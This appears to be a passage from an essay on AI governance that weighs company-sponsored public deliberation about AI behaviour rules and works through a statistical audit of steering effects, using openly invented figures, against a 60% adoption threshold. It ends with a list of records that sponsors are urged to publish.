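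In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators engaged by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies define, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Likewise, if the sponsor of a forum on AI behaviour picks the auditor and defines what counts as steering, the sponsor's critics have little reason to believe a favourable audit.

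*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) criticises a safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and paying for. The companies say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while the AI body has no such oversight. Forums run by companies have the same weakness, because nobody can make the company publish an awkward result or act on it.

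Deliberation that is independent of the companies is likely to be slower and reach fewer people, as Landemore's own August plan illustrates. She proposed starting with a worldwide consultation on the companies' platforms, because no government or broadcaster has two-way contact with so many people. AI models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions run by AI facilitators would then revise the draft, and local, national and global citizens' assemblies could later amend or replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them.

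The comparison is fair but leaves out that a first draft also shapes the debate about its replacement. Later assemblies might amend the models' text when they would otherwise have written something quite different. Organisers could test this by giving the draft to a random half of the later groups and having the other half start without it. If the two halves reached similar principles, the draft from the companies' models would have saved time without determining the result.

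An independent assembly can also be steered, since someone still writes the briefing and chairs the groups. But its organisers have less to gain from a particular answer and less reason to hide an unwelcome test result. The sponsors who provide its money and official standing will also have their own preferences. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026. For now, most rules will probably keep coming from companies, so outsiders need a way to audit them.

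### A worked audit with a 60% threshold

Suppose a company promises to adopt any rule that at least 60% of participants support after deliberation. One rule gets 64% and another gets 82%. If steering could have added up to 6 points, the first rule might have had only 58% support without steering, so it fails the audit. The second would still have had at least 76%, so it passes.

The 6 points have to come from tests in the same forum. Imagine an online forum of 6,500 people in groups of ten, about as many people as Meta gathered in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. An AI facilitator runs a random half of the groups, and the other half run themselves. In the final survey, a random half of the members of every group see the company's wording of the rule, and the others see a wording that its opponents consider fair. The 64% is support under the company's wording in groups with the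 AI. The invented test results for that rule are:

| What the organisers varied | Points added to support | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's wording instead of the opponents' | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The AI facilitator instead of none | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 6.0 |

The upper limit is the largest effect that the data leave plausible, calculated so that it would fall below the true effect only 5% of the time. An audit should use this limit, since a small forum may show no effect only because it has too few groups to detect one. With 38 groups instead of 650, and the same measured effect of 0.3 points, the upper limit for the facilitator alone would be more than 11 points.

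Adding the two limits is cautious, since both effects are unlikely to be at their maximum together. Combining the uncertainties statistically would give a total limit of about 4.6 points, which still leaves the first rule at 59.4%, just short of the threshold. But a rule with 65% support would pass if the uncertainties were combined this way and fail if the limits were added, so the company has to choose the method, as well as the threshold, before it sees the results. Allowing for sampling uncertainty would take another 2 or 3 points off the support for both rules.

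Failing the audit does not mean that the public rejected the rule. Steering can also reduce support, and these tests cannot rule out that the wording and the facilitator lowered support for a rule by about 3 points. A rule that ended with 58% might have had 61% without them. This matters most for rules that would restrict the company, because a sponsor could use a narrow failure as an excuse to drop them.

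A sponsor cannot take the 6 points from another study, because moderators' influence varies too much between studies. Tanzania's passive facilitators had almost no measurable influence, while the scripted moderators at Yale changed support by about 20 points. A company could therefore cite Tanzania to justify adopting the 64% rule, and a critic could cite Yale to justify rejecting it. The 5.5-point shift in Google DeepMind's donation experiments is close to 6, but it is a change in one charity's share of the money, not in the share of people who supported something.

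Even within one forum, the size of a shift in support measured for one rule may not apply to another. On a standard statistical model for percentages, an influence that raises support from 50% to 56% would raise it from 82% to only about 85%. Organisers should therefore test every rule that ends up near the threshold.

The 6 points also measure only the effect of what the organisers varied. Everyone in this forum read the same briefing, so the figure excludes the effect of any argument it left out. The 82% rule could lose another 16 points to such an omission and still reach the threshold, whereas any further loss would leave the 64% rule below it.

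### What a sponsor should publish

An outsider can repeat an audit like this only if the sponsor publishes the necessary records, preferably in the order it makes the decisions.

1. Before recruiting anyone, the sponsor should publish what it will do with the results, the threshold for adopting a rule, the planned tests and the results that would count as a warning.
2. It should name who paid for the forum and who chose the questions, experts and software, and list the proposals and arguments they rejected, with reasons.
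3. It should report how many people it invited, how many took part, and how the two groups differed in their attitudes to AI.
4. It should publish the briefings, the exact models and their instructions and, with participants' consent, anonymised transcripts.
5. It should give opinions before and after for participants and a comparison group, including how many people moved in each direction. If nobody discussed anything, it should describe the exercise as a survey.
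6. It should report every test of wording, briefing, facilitator, conformity and demand effects, with the largest effect each test leaves possible, including tests that found nothing.
7. For each rule, it should show the original result, every edit by staff or a model, and whether participants approved the final text. It should also explain why it rejected any rule that reached the threshold.
8. It should test the model's behaviour before and after the change, and give a date by which an independent body will consider objections and can order a new test.
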